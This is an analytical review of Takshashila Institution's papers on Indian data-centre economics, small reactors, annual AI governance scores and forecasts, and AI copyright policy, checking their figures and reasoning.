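Sen's number of chips is too high because he divides 500 kilowatts by the 700 watts that an H100 can draw, which omits the power used by the rest of the server. Nvidia's eight-GPU server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1,275 watts per GPU, which allows roughly 390 GPUs per MW.

Chips also reduce India's advantage from lower construction costs. If each GPU costs $30,000, including its share of the server, the hardware for 1 MW costs about $11.7 million in either country. With the building included, the total is $18.7 million in India and $21.7 million in the United States, so India is 14 per cent cheaper overall, compared with 30 per cent for the building alone.

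The water estimates are the least certain. At Sen's rate, the 1.2 GW of capacity that existed in 2025 would use 31 billion litres a year, and 17 GW would use 434 billion. But she also says a 100 MW centre uses up to 730 million litres, or 7.3 million per MW. The Week's *India’s data centre boom has a power problem* (2026) puts the water consumption of India's data centres at 150 billion litres in 2025, or 125 million per MW using Sen's capacity figure.

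Physics can narrow this range. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 million joules of heat, so a 1 MW data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 0.42 litres a second, or 13 million litres a year. Some systems use perhaps twice that, because operators flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind, while others use much less. Both of Sen's rates are therefore possible for different designs. The Week's number is nearly ten times too high for cooling alone, so it probably includes water that power stations use to generate the electricity. Better estimates will need better data, but DW reports that Indian data centres, unlike European ones, do not have to disclose their water consumption.

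Sen considers power the main bottleneck. A constant load of 17 GW would require about 20.4 GW from power stations at the current rate of losses. She argues that solar power cannot meet a steady demand because Indian solar plants produce on average only 16 to 20 per cent of their rated capacity. That figure determines how many panels a data centre would need, but supplying power at night is the harder problem. Her price table suggests that suppliers can solve it, at least for some customers. Round-the-clock renewable power from a plant that the users partly own costs 7.6 to 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, less than the average of 8.5 cents for grid power. Diesel power costs 28 cents, so a data centre that replaced grid power with diesel for one hour in twenty would pay about 11 per cent more for its electricity.

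She compares three ways to pay for new power supply. Data centres above 100 MW could build their own power plants, all data centres could pay higher tariffs, or those above 5 MW could be required to buy bonds from NTPC, the state-owned power company. She prefers the bonds because they would fund the grid without a subsidy and pay the data centres a return. But a lack of money may not be the obstacle, and bonds would not fix the problems with tenders and contracts that Sen's later paper describes. It reports that India cancelled about 38.3 GW of renewable capacity between 2020 and 2024 because of badly designed tenders, too few bidders and delays in signing contracts to sell the power.

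Her argument about security also has a gap. She cites Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner with Russian investors, as a reason to build data centres in India. But Microsoft could have suspended the services just as easily if they had run from a data centre in Mumbai. By Sen's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 87 per cent of the market for rented cloud infrastructure, so many new Indian data centres would belong to foreign companies or serve them. These centres would bring investment but would not necessarily give India control.

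The investment is also not clearly a good deal for the public. The India Forum's *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India's Data Centres* (2026) argues that India is subsidising an industry that creates few jobs and little tax revenue. The Week warns that wholesale electricity near some American data-centre clusters costs as much as 267 per cent more than it did five years ago. India's tariffs work differently, but someone would still have to pay for the new power stations and transmission lines.

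### Small reactors

Small modular reactors are one proposed source of steady power. They would be built in sections in a factory, and each would produce up to 300 MW of electricity, about a third of the output of a large reactor. *From Gigawatts to Megawatts* (Sen, 2026) mentions data centres as one reason for the interest in them, though it covers the Indian grid as a whole. The government set aside ₹20,000 crore in 2025 and wants at least five Indian-designed reactors running by 2033. Sen expects the technology to take at least a decade to mature, which is too long because India needs more resilient power now.

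Her argument on cost is the most careful calculation in these papers. Small reactors lose economies of scale. By a common rule of thumb, the cost of a plant rises with its size to the power of 0.6, so doubling the size multiplies the cost by 2⁰·⁶, or about 1.5. A 300 MW reactor therefore costs about 1.62 times as much per MW as a 1,000 MW one:

(300 ÷ 1,000)⁰·⁶⁻¹ ≈ 1.62

Mass production has to make up the difference. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time the total number built doubles. Sen takes the number of units needed to catch up from a study by Nøland, Hjelmeland and Korpås. The same formula gives the number for India's own design, the 200 MW Bharat Small Modular Reactor, which starts further behind because it is smaller.

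| Learning rate | 300 MW reactors needed | 200 MW reactors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 671 | About 6,000 |
| 10 per cent | 24 | About 69 |
| 15 per cent | 8 | About 16 |

Sen reports projected learning rates of 5 to 10 per cent. No country has built enough of these reactors to measure the rate, and the table shows how much the rate matters. At any of the three rates, five reactors would not be enough. They would also supply at most 1 GW, against the 17 GW that Sen hopes data centres will use by 2030. The Indian design had only in-principle approval in March 2026, and construction will take five to six years after final approval. Small reactors could still be worth building for other reasons, such as reusing the sites and grid connections of old coal plants, but they cannot power the data centres planned for this decade.

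### The war in West Asia

The 2026 war with Iran gave the programme a new argument for India as a data-centre hub. Takshashila Institution's *Impact Of The West Asian War On AI Development and Diffusion*, published in April, reports that Iran struck Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the first confirmed military attacks on commercial cloud data centres. The Gulf states had been attracting such centres with cheap energy, sovereign wealth and access to American chips. According to the paper, companies will probably keep their existing centres there but weigh the danger before building more. Some of the new investment could then go to India, which already offers a 20-year tax holiday.

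The paper also traces the war's effects on chips. Attacks on Qatar's gas industry took about 30 per cent of the world's helium capacity offline, and chip factories use helium for cooling. South Korea, which makes most of the memory for AI chips, gets much of its fuel through the Strait of Hormuz. The paper predicts higher prices, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones. It does not predict a collapse in supply, because chipmakers can outbid other buyers for helium.

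Its account of the financing is less reliable. It says that debt, rather than the companies' own cash, is paying for the boom in data centres, but it puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2025 at $443 billion and their new debt at $121 billion. Even if all the debt went into data centres, it would cover only 27 per cent of the spending. Higher interest rates would still hurt companies that borrow heavily.

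Whether India gains overall depends on effects that the paper describes but does not measure. A weaker rupee makes imported GPUs more expensive, and investors may withdraw from emerging markets in a crisis. India also imports gas from West Asia, and more than 60 per cent of its internet traffic passes through the region and lands at Mumbai. Cuts to cables in the Red Sea in September 2025 slowed connections across much of the country. A foreign customer who moved from the Gulf to Mumbai would avoid the missiles but might still depend on the same cables.

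The projects under way in India do not yet show that the war has diverted investment. Google is setting up three data centres around Visakhapatnam on the east coast, but in October 2025, months before the strikes, Sen had already listed Google among the companies planning large projects in India. Stronger evidence would be a company cancelling an expansion in the Gulf and building the same capacity in India. The new data centres would still need power, and according to the paper, the electricity reforms needed to supply it face strong political resistance.

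## Annual reports on AI governance: scores and forecasts

Since 2025 Takshashila has published a yearly comparison of how governments, companies and international bodies govern AI. In *State of AI Governance, 2024*, published on 16 April 2025, Reddy, Panicker and colleagues scored the United States, the European Union (EU), China and India and made 11 forecasts for the year ahead. In February 2026 Goswami and colleagues updated the comparison, graded the 11 forecasts and made 15 more. Bharath Reddy, Goswami, Sridhar Krishna and Anwesha Sen worked on both reports, so comparing the two mostly means comparing one group's opinions at two dates.

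### How the authors score governments

The authors give each government a score from 0 to 10 on five criteria.

| Criterion | What counts towards the score |
|---|---|
| Transparency and accountability | Testing, disclosure, licensing, penalties and ways to complain |
| Promotion of innovation | Funding for infrastructure, open markets, training and research |
| Geopolitical considerations | Securing the inputs to AI and denying them to other countries |
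| Societal well-being | Protecting people from harm and reducing environmental costs |
| State capacity to govern | Money, institutions and skilled staff to enforce the rules |

Both reports plot the scores on a chart and justify them with lists of laws and programmes, but neither gives the numbers in its text or explains what separates a 4 from a 6. The authors admit to "some subjectivity" but do not say whether they scored separately or agreed on each number together. In both years they used AI tools for analysis as well as copy-editing, and they do not say whether the tools played any part in the scoring.

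Scores like these can still show how informed people rank four governments when the differences are large. The EU requires tests, registration and record-keeping for high-risk AI systems, and can fine a company up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a prohibited use. India relies mainly on voluntary guidelines, so almost any sensible rubric would place the EU higher on transparency and accountability.

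Small differences mean much less, especially between years. Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point, which would be quite good for a judgement this broad. The difference between two years' scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Even if nothing had changed in any of the four jurisdictions, about one score in six would move by two points or more, which is about three of the 20 scores on the chart. The team also changed, so a country's score could move because of a new scorer instead of a new law. Rijesh Panicker and Adya Madhavan worked only on the April 2025 report, and Shobhankita Reddy only on the one from February 2026.

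The criteria also overlap. Reddy and colleagues list China's requirement that AI companies filter content under both geopolitical considerations and societal well-being, so one rule could raise two scores. It is doubtful that censorship belongs under well-being, because a filter may protect the government from criticism rather than protect users from scams. A country can also score well on geopolitics by withholding chips from others, including India, so adding up the five scores, which Reddy and colleagues do not do, would not produce a measure of good governance.

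Other groups have tried to make such judgements easier to check. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) rates 40 countries on 43 indicators, grouped into 17 dimensions and four pillars. Someone who thinks a country's score is wrong can look for the indicator responsible. Choosing the indicators still requires judgement, and scoring 43 of them is far more work than a think tank can easily repeat every year for one report. Takshashila could get much of the benefit by publishing a page that describes what a 2, a 5 and an 8 mean for each criterion, and by having two people score separately before they compare results.

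### Innovation over accountability

The lists of measures tell a reader more than the scores do. The authors' accounts of the four jurisdictions changed as follows.

| | April 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal rules in doubt after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI | Most federal safety rules gone; states have become the main regulators |
| European Union | The most comprehensive rules of the four | The same rules, with a proposal to delay and simplify some of them |
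| China | Central control through algorithm filing, security reviews and content monitoring | Stricter labelling and cybersecurity rules, and a push to spread AI through the economy |
| India | Few rules that apply across sectors; guidelines in draft | Final guidelines, still voluntary; mandatory labels for synthetic content |

Goswami and colleagues concluded from this that in 2025 "every major power chose innovation over accountability". Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, later restated this conclusion with "safety" in place of "accountability", which changes its meaning. A government could enforce accountability without much attention to safety if it made companies pay for any harm their models cause but required no tests before release.

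The verdict fits the American federal government best. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. His administration also stopped work on comprehensive safety-testing standards and ended a programme to recruit AI specialists into government. Its new measures mostly help the industry, such as faster permits for data centres that cost over $500 million or draw over 100 megawatts. It kept risk-management rules for high-risk AI in federal agencies. Congress also passed one notable restriction, the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a complaint.

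While the federal government prioritized innovation, California, Colorado and other states were still adding AI obligations that apply to many of the same companies. Goswami and colleagues count over 70 AI laws in at least 27 states in 2025. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *AI policy how are governments responding*, reports that state legislatures passed 150 AI-related bills that year, up from fewer than 10 in 2020. The two counts probably define an AI law differently, but both are high. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same split between federal deregulation and record activity in the states.

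For the EU, the verdict is right about the direction of change but wrong about the level of regulation. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and most leading developers signed a code of practice on transparency, copyright and safety. The European Commission then proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would postpone key requirements of the AI Act, remove others and simplify compliance for smaller firms. Enforcement was also behind schedule, as only three member states had fully designated the authorities the act requires. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May 2025 that Europe's turn towards deregulation put democratic safeguards at risk and would not fix the real obstacles to European AI, such as underfunding and dependence on foreign infrastructure. This is good evidence that the EU was moving towards the American position, but companies in the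 EU still had more binding duties at the end of 2025 than at the start.

China tightened its rules too. It required companies to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata, and amended its Cybersecurity Law to raise penalties from January 2026. At the same time, it launched a trillion-yuan fund for long-term investment in technology and pushed AI into schools, factories and government offices. By the authors' criterion, which counts disclosure, licensing and penalties regardless of who benefits, China increased accountability in 2025 while promoting innovation. But much of its regulation makes companies answer to the state and gives citizens little power over companies or the state. The authors judge enforcement strong for algorithm filing and weak for labels.

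India's approach is closer to that of the American federal government, though India had few rules to remove. The Indian government chose self-regulation and left specific risks to regulators in fields such as finance and health. Goswami and colleagues write that American export controls "continue to limit India's access to cutting-edge chips", but this is doubtful because the only control they name that would have limited India's purchases, the AI Diffusion Framework, never took effect.

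"Every major power" here means the four that the report covers. Burges Salmon notes that Japan, Italy and South Korea each passed a national AI law in 2025. These laws show how much the verdict depends on which countries are included, though they don't refute it, since a law can promote AI as much as restrain it. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that all four governments put more effort into building up their AI industries in 2025 and that only the US government dismantled much of its existing oversight to do so.

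### Companies

The reports also compare eight companies: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic, Amazon, Accenture and Deloitte. Reddy and colleagues scored them on their principles, risk mitigation, transparency, governance structure and openness to outside oversight. Goswami and colleagues kept these five headings but dropped the scores because they found the companies' approaches too varied to measure. They still scored governments, to which the same objection applies at least as strongly.

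Narrower questions make it possible to score varied companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on a set list of indicators and asks each company to report on them. In December 2025 xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14 points. Scores are still hard to compare across years, because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 to raise the standard and cover new subjects. Takshashila's eight companies do not include xAI, Midjourney or any Chinese developer, although Goswami and colleagues say Chinese labs make most of the leading open-weight models.

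All eight companies have published principles, and most describe how they assess risks. Outside scrutiny varies more. Anthropic lets METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, explore what its models can do, but the authors found no mention of outside oversight at Accenture. Reddy and colleagues had thought it hard to know whether companies put their principles into practice. Goswami and colleagues went further and concluded that when speed and safety conflict, companies choose speed "more often than not", to be first to market.

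This may be true, but the evidence doesn't test it. Goswami and colleagues rely mostly on the companies' own policy pages and summarise each in a sentence or two. A test would need cases in which a company had to choose, such as a model it released before finishing the safety tests. The April 2025 report included two critical items under governance structure: Google's removal of the researcher Timnit Gebru after she resisted orders to halt critical research, and the safety concerns of former OpenAI employees. Goswami and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion but left both items out of the text, though articles about them are still in the list of sources.

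Relying on policy pages also led to mistakes. Reddy and colleagues correctly reported that Google had replaced its 2018 principles with a shorter set (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress). A year later, Goswami and colleagues listed the seven old principles and wrote that they still applied, although Google had dropped them in February 2025, along with a promise not to build AI for weapons. The governance structure entry for Mistral describes the company's legal form and its software's administrator settings, neither of which shows who inside Mistral can stop a release.

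### International forums

The Takshashila reports find that forums such as the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, and the Global Partnership on AI agree on principles but do not bind their members. The focus of the AI summits moved from extreme risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 to company commitments in Seoul in 2024, and then to public-interest uses and sustainability in Paris in February 2025. In Paris, 58 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The summaries of both reports wrongly list the United States and the EU as refusing to sign, but the detailed pages correctly name the United States and the United Kingdom.

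In the earlier report, Reddy and colleagues thought forums could bring countries' rules closer together. Goswami and colleagues later wrote that forums mostly let governments share concerns without changing much. Both reports use the Paris refusals as their main example, so the more pessimistic conclusion does not rest on a new failure. Goswami and colleagues discuss WAICO, the international organisation China proposed in July 2025, only in their pages on China, though it belongs in any assessment of where global rules might come from.

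Outside observers mostly share the pessimism. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, thought the Paris summit revealed fundamental disagreements, with many states putting AI sovereignty and market dominance ahead of global rules based on human rights. Global Partners Digital, a civil-society group, wrote in *The AI Governance Void* (2026) that it left the next summit, in India in February 2026, unsure where progress on safe and accountable AI could take place. The group also complained that the host government seemed too close to the companies whose investment it wanted.

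### The forecasts for 2025

Goswami and colleagues reprinted all 11 forecasts and graded each one. The table shortens the wording.

| Forecast | Region | Confidence | Authors' grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds in AI rules will lose their relevance | Global | High | Held in part |
| Investment in sovereign cloud infrastructure will increase | Global | High | Held |
| China and the EU will keep promoting open models; DeepSeek and Mistral will stay open | China, EU | High | Held |
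| IndiaAI compute will go underused | India | High | Failed |
| Governments will keep putting innovation ahead of accountability and well-being | Global | Moderate | Held |
| US chip restrictions on China will not escalate further | US | High | Held in part |
| Washington will drop or greatly weaken federal rules on AI safety and bias | US | Moderate | Held |
| A few companies will withhold AI products from the EU, which might soften enforcement | EU | Moderate | Held |
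| The AI Diffusion Framework will not stop state-of-the-art Chinese models | China | Moderate | Held in part |
| Indian regulation will focus on content harmful to the government or society | India | Moderate | Held |
| Companies will need more internal AI governance and appoint chief responsible AI officers | Companies | Moderate | Held in part |

Six of the eleven forecasts came true, four partly came true and one was wrong. The high-confidence forecasts were less accurate than the moderate-confidence ones. Of the five high-confidence forecasts, two came true, two partly came true and one was wrong. Of the six moderate-confidence forecasts, four came true and two partly came true.

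The sample is too small to prove much. If the five "high" labels were assigned at random among the 11 forecasts, two or fewer would fall on the six successful ones about 39 per cent of the time (in 181 of the 462 possible ways). The pattern also depends on a mistake. In April 2025 Reddy and colleagues gave the forecast on chip restrictions moderate confidence, and the Takshashila Institution's web version has the same label. The February 2026 review lists it as "high", probably through a copying error, since the change makes the authors look worse. With the original labels, two of four high-confidence forecasts held, compared with four of seven moderate-confidence ones, which is almost no difference.

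### Two doubtful grades

The chip forecast deserves a lower grade than it got. Reddy and colleagues expected no further escalation, reasoning that DeepSeek's success had made the newest chips less important. The day before their report came out, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, a requirement that stopped the sales. Washington also restricted exports of chip-design software for a few weeks from May and widened its trade blacklist in September. It later reversed or suspended these measures.

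Goswami and colleagues judged the forecast that restrictions "will not escalate further" partly accurate because restrictions were by then well below their level under Biden, though for diplomatic and economic reasons and not because of DeepSeek. That grade is fair if the forecast was about the level of restrictions after a year. But the wording more naturally means that Washington would not add any restrictions, and in that sense the forecast was already wrong when Takshashila published it.

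Goswami and colleagues marked only the IndiaAI forecast as a failure, but it may have been right. Reddy and colleagues had predicted that the mission's compute would go underused because too few qualified users would want it and the application process would deter others. Goswami and colleagues graded the forecast on GPUs on offer and money allocated, which measure supply and commitments rather than use. Roughly 15,000 GPUs were in use that month, less than 40% of those on offer.

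There is also an argument for the authors' grade. When they made the forecast, the government planned to supply 18,693 GPUs, and 15,000 in use would be about 80 per cent of that. The expansion to 38,000 made use look low. The forecast did not specify which total would count or what share would be too small.

If the chip forecast failed and the IndiaAI forecast held, then under the original labels three of the four high-confidence forecasts held, compared with four of the seven moderate-confidence ones, so the high-confidence forecasts did better. Correcting one label and changing two arguable grades is enough to reverse the result.

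Numerical probabilities would make the record more informative, because forecasters can then use a measure called the Brier score. For each forecast it takes

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and then averages the results. Lower is better. If "high" meant 80 per cent, "moderate" meant 60 per cent and a forecast that held in part counted as half, the authors' own grades and labels would give an average of 0.14. Someone who said 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.16, which is barely worse. With the corrected label and the two changed grades, the authors would score 0.11 and the coin-tosser 0.18. The authors did not choose these probabilities, so the scores only illustrate how much those three changes matter.

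### Easy forecasts and circular grades

Some of the other grades are too generous because the predicted event had already happened. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, three months before the forecasts appeared, but Goswami and colleagues still counted the revocation in favour of two forecasts, one on compute thresholds and one on federal safety rules. Outside Washington, the thresholds became more important. The EU kept its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. The forecast that thresholds would no longer matter therefore looks closer to a failure than to a partial success. Apple and Meta had also withheld AI products from the EU in 2024, so it took little foresight to predict that a few companies would do so again.

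The forecast that governments would keep putting innovation first is almost the same as the main verdict of the February 2026 report. The authors judged their own prediction, using their own reading of the year as evidence. They could have tested it better by choosing a measure in advance, such as the number of binding duties each government added or repealed.

The forecast about the AI Diffusion Framework could not be tested because the US government repealed the framework first. Takshashila's report graded the forecast as partly accurate, but forecasters normally cancel a question if its condition is never met.

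Investment in sovereign infrastructure did increase, though not all the evidence cited for this is specific to sovereign infrastructure. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that Europe and Central Asia grew from 3 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in 2018 to 44 in 2025, while South Asia had two. This supports the forecast for Europe, where the growth had begun years earlier. Goswami and colleagues also cite faster American permits for data centres and Indian tax holidays. Those measures can help any company build, including foreign cloud providers, so they may increase capacity in a country without giving its government more control over it.

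Readers can see these weaknesses only because Takshashila recorded its forecasts, stated its confidence in them and reviewed them within a year. It also gave itself a lower grade on IndiaAI than the evidence required.

### The forecasts for 2026

Of the 15 forecasts for 2026, nine are rated high confidence, five moderate and one low. The high-confidence share rose from 36% the previous year, by the original labels, to 60%, though nothing in that year's results justified the increase.

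Takshashila has not yet graded these forecasts. The grades below are independent and provisional. They cover six of the forecasts and are based on events up to November 2026.

| Forecast | Confidence | Provisional grade |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and some member states will keep pressing to dilute the EU's AI Act | High | Held |
| Lawsuits between Washington and the states will define American AI governance, which will settle on light federal rules | High | Undecided |
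| Chinese labs will keep leading the rankings of open-weight models | High | Held |
| China will tighten its controls on human-like chatbots | Moderate | Held |
| After India's tax holiday, foreign companies will set up data centres there that serve global clients | High | Held in part |
| Indian-language models will keep getting money but find few users | High | Undecided |

The pressure on the AI Act succeeded. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It weakened the act by postponing the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The authors had predicted only that the pressure would continue, which was close to certain while the proposal was under discussion.

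The forecast about American courts is much bolder. It is based on Trump's executive order of December 2025, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge "onerous" state laws and made some federal funding conditional on states not enforcing them. Goswami and colleagues expected several states, probably including California, Colorado and New York, to sue and ask judges to block the order. But the federal government would be the plaintiff in the task force's cases, so a major legal conflict could arise without the suits they described.

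Despite the order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, in December 2025. Goswami and colleagues mistakenly listed it as still awaiting her signature. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). States were therefore still regulating AI a year after the order, and light federal rules had not replaced their laws.

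High confidence was a poor choice for this forecast because four things must all happen: lawsuits must define the year, several states must sue, they must seek injunctions, and the result must be light federal regulation. If each part were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). The parts are related, which raises that chance, but the forecast cannot be more likely than its least likely part.

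Chinese labs kept their lead in open-weight models. In September 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Xiaomi chose the comparison, so the order of the three models may not be reliable. Takshashila also expected open weights to help Chinese models spread despite worries about data. Sarvam's decision to host several Chinese models on Indian servers fits that expectation.

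China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that the two companies would switch off some of their products. The authors' moderate confidence in the rules was oddly cautious, since Beijing had the power to impose them and had issued a draft in December 2025. They were more confident about the outcome of American lawsuits that nobody had filed.

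Foreign companies are building data centres in India, but the evidence does not show that the tax holiday is the reason. Google's project around Visakhapatnam was under way before the government announced the tax holiday. Showing that the forecast held in full would require an example of a company that decided to build after the announcement, and a record of how much of its data centre's work is for customers abroad.

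Funding for Indian-language models continued, mainly through subsidised GPUs. The number of users is harder to establish. Goswami and colleagues cite more than 350 models from Bhashini, the government's language programme, as an achievement, but that count does not show whether anyone uses them. Sarvam's move into hosting foreign models could mean that customers prefer those to its own, or that a cloud business needs a wide selection, as Amazon's and Microsoft's do. Downloads, paid subscriptions or the number of government services that run on an Indian model would be better evidence of use, and the authors could still choose one of these measures before they grade the forecast.

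The three forecasts that held all extended a trend visible in February 2026. Others among the 15 would be hard to get wrong. One, for example, is that Chinese policy will "continue to balance" strategic autonomy with global competitiveness, which could fit either a ban on American chips or a decision to admit them.

Their riskiest forecast is that developers of frontier models will face a profitability crisis, which will lead some of them to relax their safeguards to win users, such as those who want sexual or politically slanted content. The forecast would be very informative if it came true, because it links a company's finances to its conduct. But it includes no definition of a crisis. A developer can double its sales and still lose money, and it can relax a safeguard for reasons unrelated to its losses. Grading the forecast fairly would require comparing developers under financial pressure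 with others and checking which of them relaxed their safeguards.

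## Advice to government on AI rules, and what became of it

The programme's annual reports compare how governments regulate AI. In other papers, submissions and blog posts, its researchers advise the Indian government on its own rules. Their advice has mostly stayed the same since 2023: keep AI markets competitive, regulate risky uses more strictly than harmless ones, and do not give a single body control of a market. The government's approach is now similar in several respects, but there is no good evidence that Takshashila caused this.

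### A Pathway to AI Governance

Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest statement of the programme's position in *A Pathway to AI Governance*, which dates from November 2023 and was revised in June 2024. They asked what the government should want at each stage of AI production.

They worried most that a few companies would control several stages at once. Google, for example, has its own chips, data, cloud service, models and applications, so a start-up that rents Google's computers may also compete with Google's products. They also worried about state surveillance, disinformation, AI's use of energy and water, and biased decisions on jobs, credit and policing.

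| Stage | Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Large platforms keep users' data to themselves | A market in which people consent to each use of their data; release of government datasets |
| Compute | Cloud companies charge customers to move their data elsewhere | Light rules, with an industry-led body to set standards; some sovereign computing capacity |
| Models | Few companies can afford to build the largest ones | Regular grants for open-source projects, Indian or foreign |
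| Applications | Bias, surveillance and disinformation | Safeguards that depend on the risk of each use |

For applications, the paper recommends something like the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute, which is a guide to identifying, measuring and managing an AI system's risks. A bank could use it to avoid biased lending, but because the framework is voluntary, it cannot stop a government from spying on its citizens. The paper also relies on India's data-protection act of 2023, which lets the central government exempt its own agencies. The paper names the state as a possible abuser of AI but proposes nothing that would bind it.

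The data market is modelled on India's account aggregator system, in which licensed intermediaries pass a person's financial records from one company to another with that person's consent. Reddy and colleagues admit that the design behind this system does not suit the training of AI models. It could help a lender assess a borrower, but it would not solve the problem they set out to address, which is that start-ups lack the training data that the big platforms hold.

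They also wanted sovereign computing resources for industry and universities as well as the armed forces. Bharath Reddy was less favourable to public compute when he criticised the government's ₹10,000 crore plan.

The paper does not recommend either a single AI law or reliance on existing laws. Safeguards that vary with how AI is used would fit either approach, since the EU's AI Act, a single law, also sorts uses by risk. Takshashila's later writing tends to oppose new legislation, but only case by case, without a general argument about statutes.

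### A procedure for choosing rules

Reddy and Naik (2025), in *A Framework for Governing Emerging Technologies*, proposed a procedure that officials could apply to any new technology. They adapted it from a guide to policy analysis by Eugene Bardach, an American political scientist. It has eight steps:

1. Understand the technology, its supply chain and its maturity.
2. Identify the people and organisations it affects, and their concerns.
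3. Confront the moral dilemmas.
4. Narrow down the objectives.
5. List alternative policies and the criteria for judging them.
6. Project the outcome of each policy.
7. Weigh the trade-offs and decide.
8. Explain the decision.

The procedure responds to what other scholars call the pacing problem: technology spreads faster than governments can write laws for it. Reddy and Naik favour "soft law", such as consultations and supervised trials, because officials can revise it quickly. They would reserve government action largely for market failures, where a free market leaves society worse off. If buyers know less than sellers, for example, the government can require disclosure.

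The framework's example of a trade-off is protecting consumers from AI. A government could encourage disclosure, set standards, require audits or impose fines. Under the framework, officials would compare these options on effectiveness, efficiency, timeliness, administrative capacity and equity. Disclosure is cheap but helps only people who can understand it. Audits reveal more, but they need skilled auditors, whom India may lack. The framework does not weight the criteria, so two officials could follow every step and still disagree.

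One of its tests, which is easy to apply, is that a well-framed problem should have at least three mutually exclusive solutions. If it has fewer, the author has probably written the preferred answer into the question. For the last step, Reddy and Naik advise authors to present the recommendation and its evidence, but say authors need not always show the alternatives they considered. Readers of Takshashila's submissions therefore often cannot tell whether the authors followed the procedure.

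### Copyright and AI training

Developers train AI models on books, articles, songs and pictures, many of which are under copyright. In December 2025 a committee of DPIIT, India's industry department, proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train on copyrighted works without asking the owners, who could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their global revenue to a central body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), which would distribute the money.

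DPIIT's *One Nation, One License, One Payment* (2025) reports that content industry representatives had unanimously asked for voluntary licences instead, while most technology companies wanted a text and data mining exception, which lets anyone copy works for computer analysis without permission.

| Option | Supporters | Can creators refuse? | Do creators get paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception without opt-out | Most technology companies consulted | No | No |
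| Exception with opt-out | A small group in the industry; Nasscom, its trade association; Takshashila | Yes | Only if they opt out and sell a licence |
| Voluntary licence | Content industry | Yes | If the two sides agree a price |
| Mandatory licence | DPIIT's committee | No | Yes, through CRCAT |

Takshashila's February 2026 response, *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, recommends a copyright exception for all publicly accessible works unless the owner opts out in a form that software can read. One such form is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated visitors should not access. Creators who opt out could join data cooperatives, which would negotiate licences for them.

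The submission's strongest objection is administrative. CRCAT would have to identify the owners of a vast number of works, check their bank details and decide how much each owner deserves, although nobody can reliably trace an AI model's answer to particular works. If it collected ₹1,000 crore a year for ten million creators, the average payment would be ₹1,000, or about $11, and checking each claim could use up much of that. But under Takshashila's plan, creators who did not opt out would get nothing.

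Its prediction that the licence would damage India's AI industry is less consistent. It warns that start-ups would move abroad to avoid paying, but also says that the licence would probably benefit Indian model developers, because they would get data while larger rivals bore most of the cost. The better argument is that if foreign developers left India to avoid the charge, Indian companies that build applications on foreign models would have fewer models to choose from.

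The submission cites Canada as a precedent, saying that platforms stopped carrying news there after a law required them to pay publishers. Meta did stop, but Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. The Canadian case shows that a company may leave or pay, depending on how much it values the market.

The opt-out also has problems that the submission does not solve. A novelist cannot edit the robots.txt file of a website that has pirated her book. If she suspects that a developer ignored her opt-out, she or her cooperative would have to prove it. Takshashila would make developers keep records of their training data, but it does not say who could inspect them. It also objects to DPIIT's demand for detailed disclosure, arguing that the data is a trade secret. Without access to the records, creators would struggle to enforce the right on which the plan depends.

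The submission is also in tension with the Pathway paper, which said companies should get a person's explicit permission before using their data. Under the submission, companies could use a person's writing until that person objects. Personal data and published work are different, but Takshashila does not explain in the submission why consent should work in opposite ways for them.

The analysis is one-sided by the standards of Reddy and Naik's framework. It projects six outcomes of DPIIT's plan, all bad, but none of its own plan. Six of its eight footnotes cite newspaper articles, blogs or newsletters that criticise DPIIT's plan, including one by Rahul Matthan, a Takshashila fellow.

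The Tribune's *Fair use or free ride?* argues that both the government's proposal and the industry's demands leave creators worse off. Takshashila answers that competing cooperatives would get creators a better price than a single state-mandated body would. That is plausible for a news archive or a film library, which a developer might want badly enough to pay for, but less so for an individual blogger.

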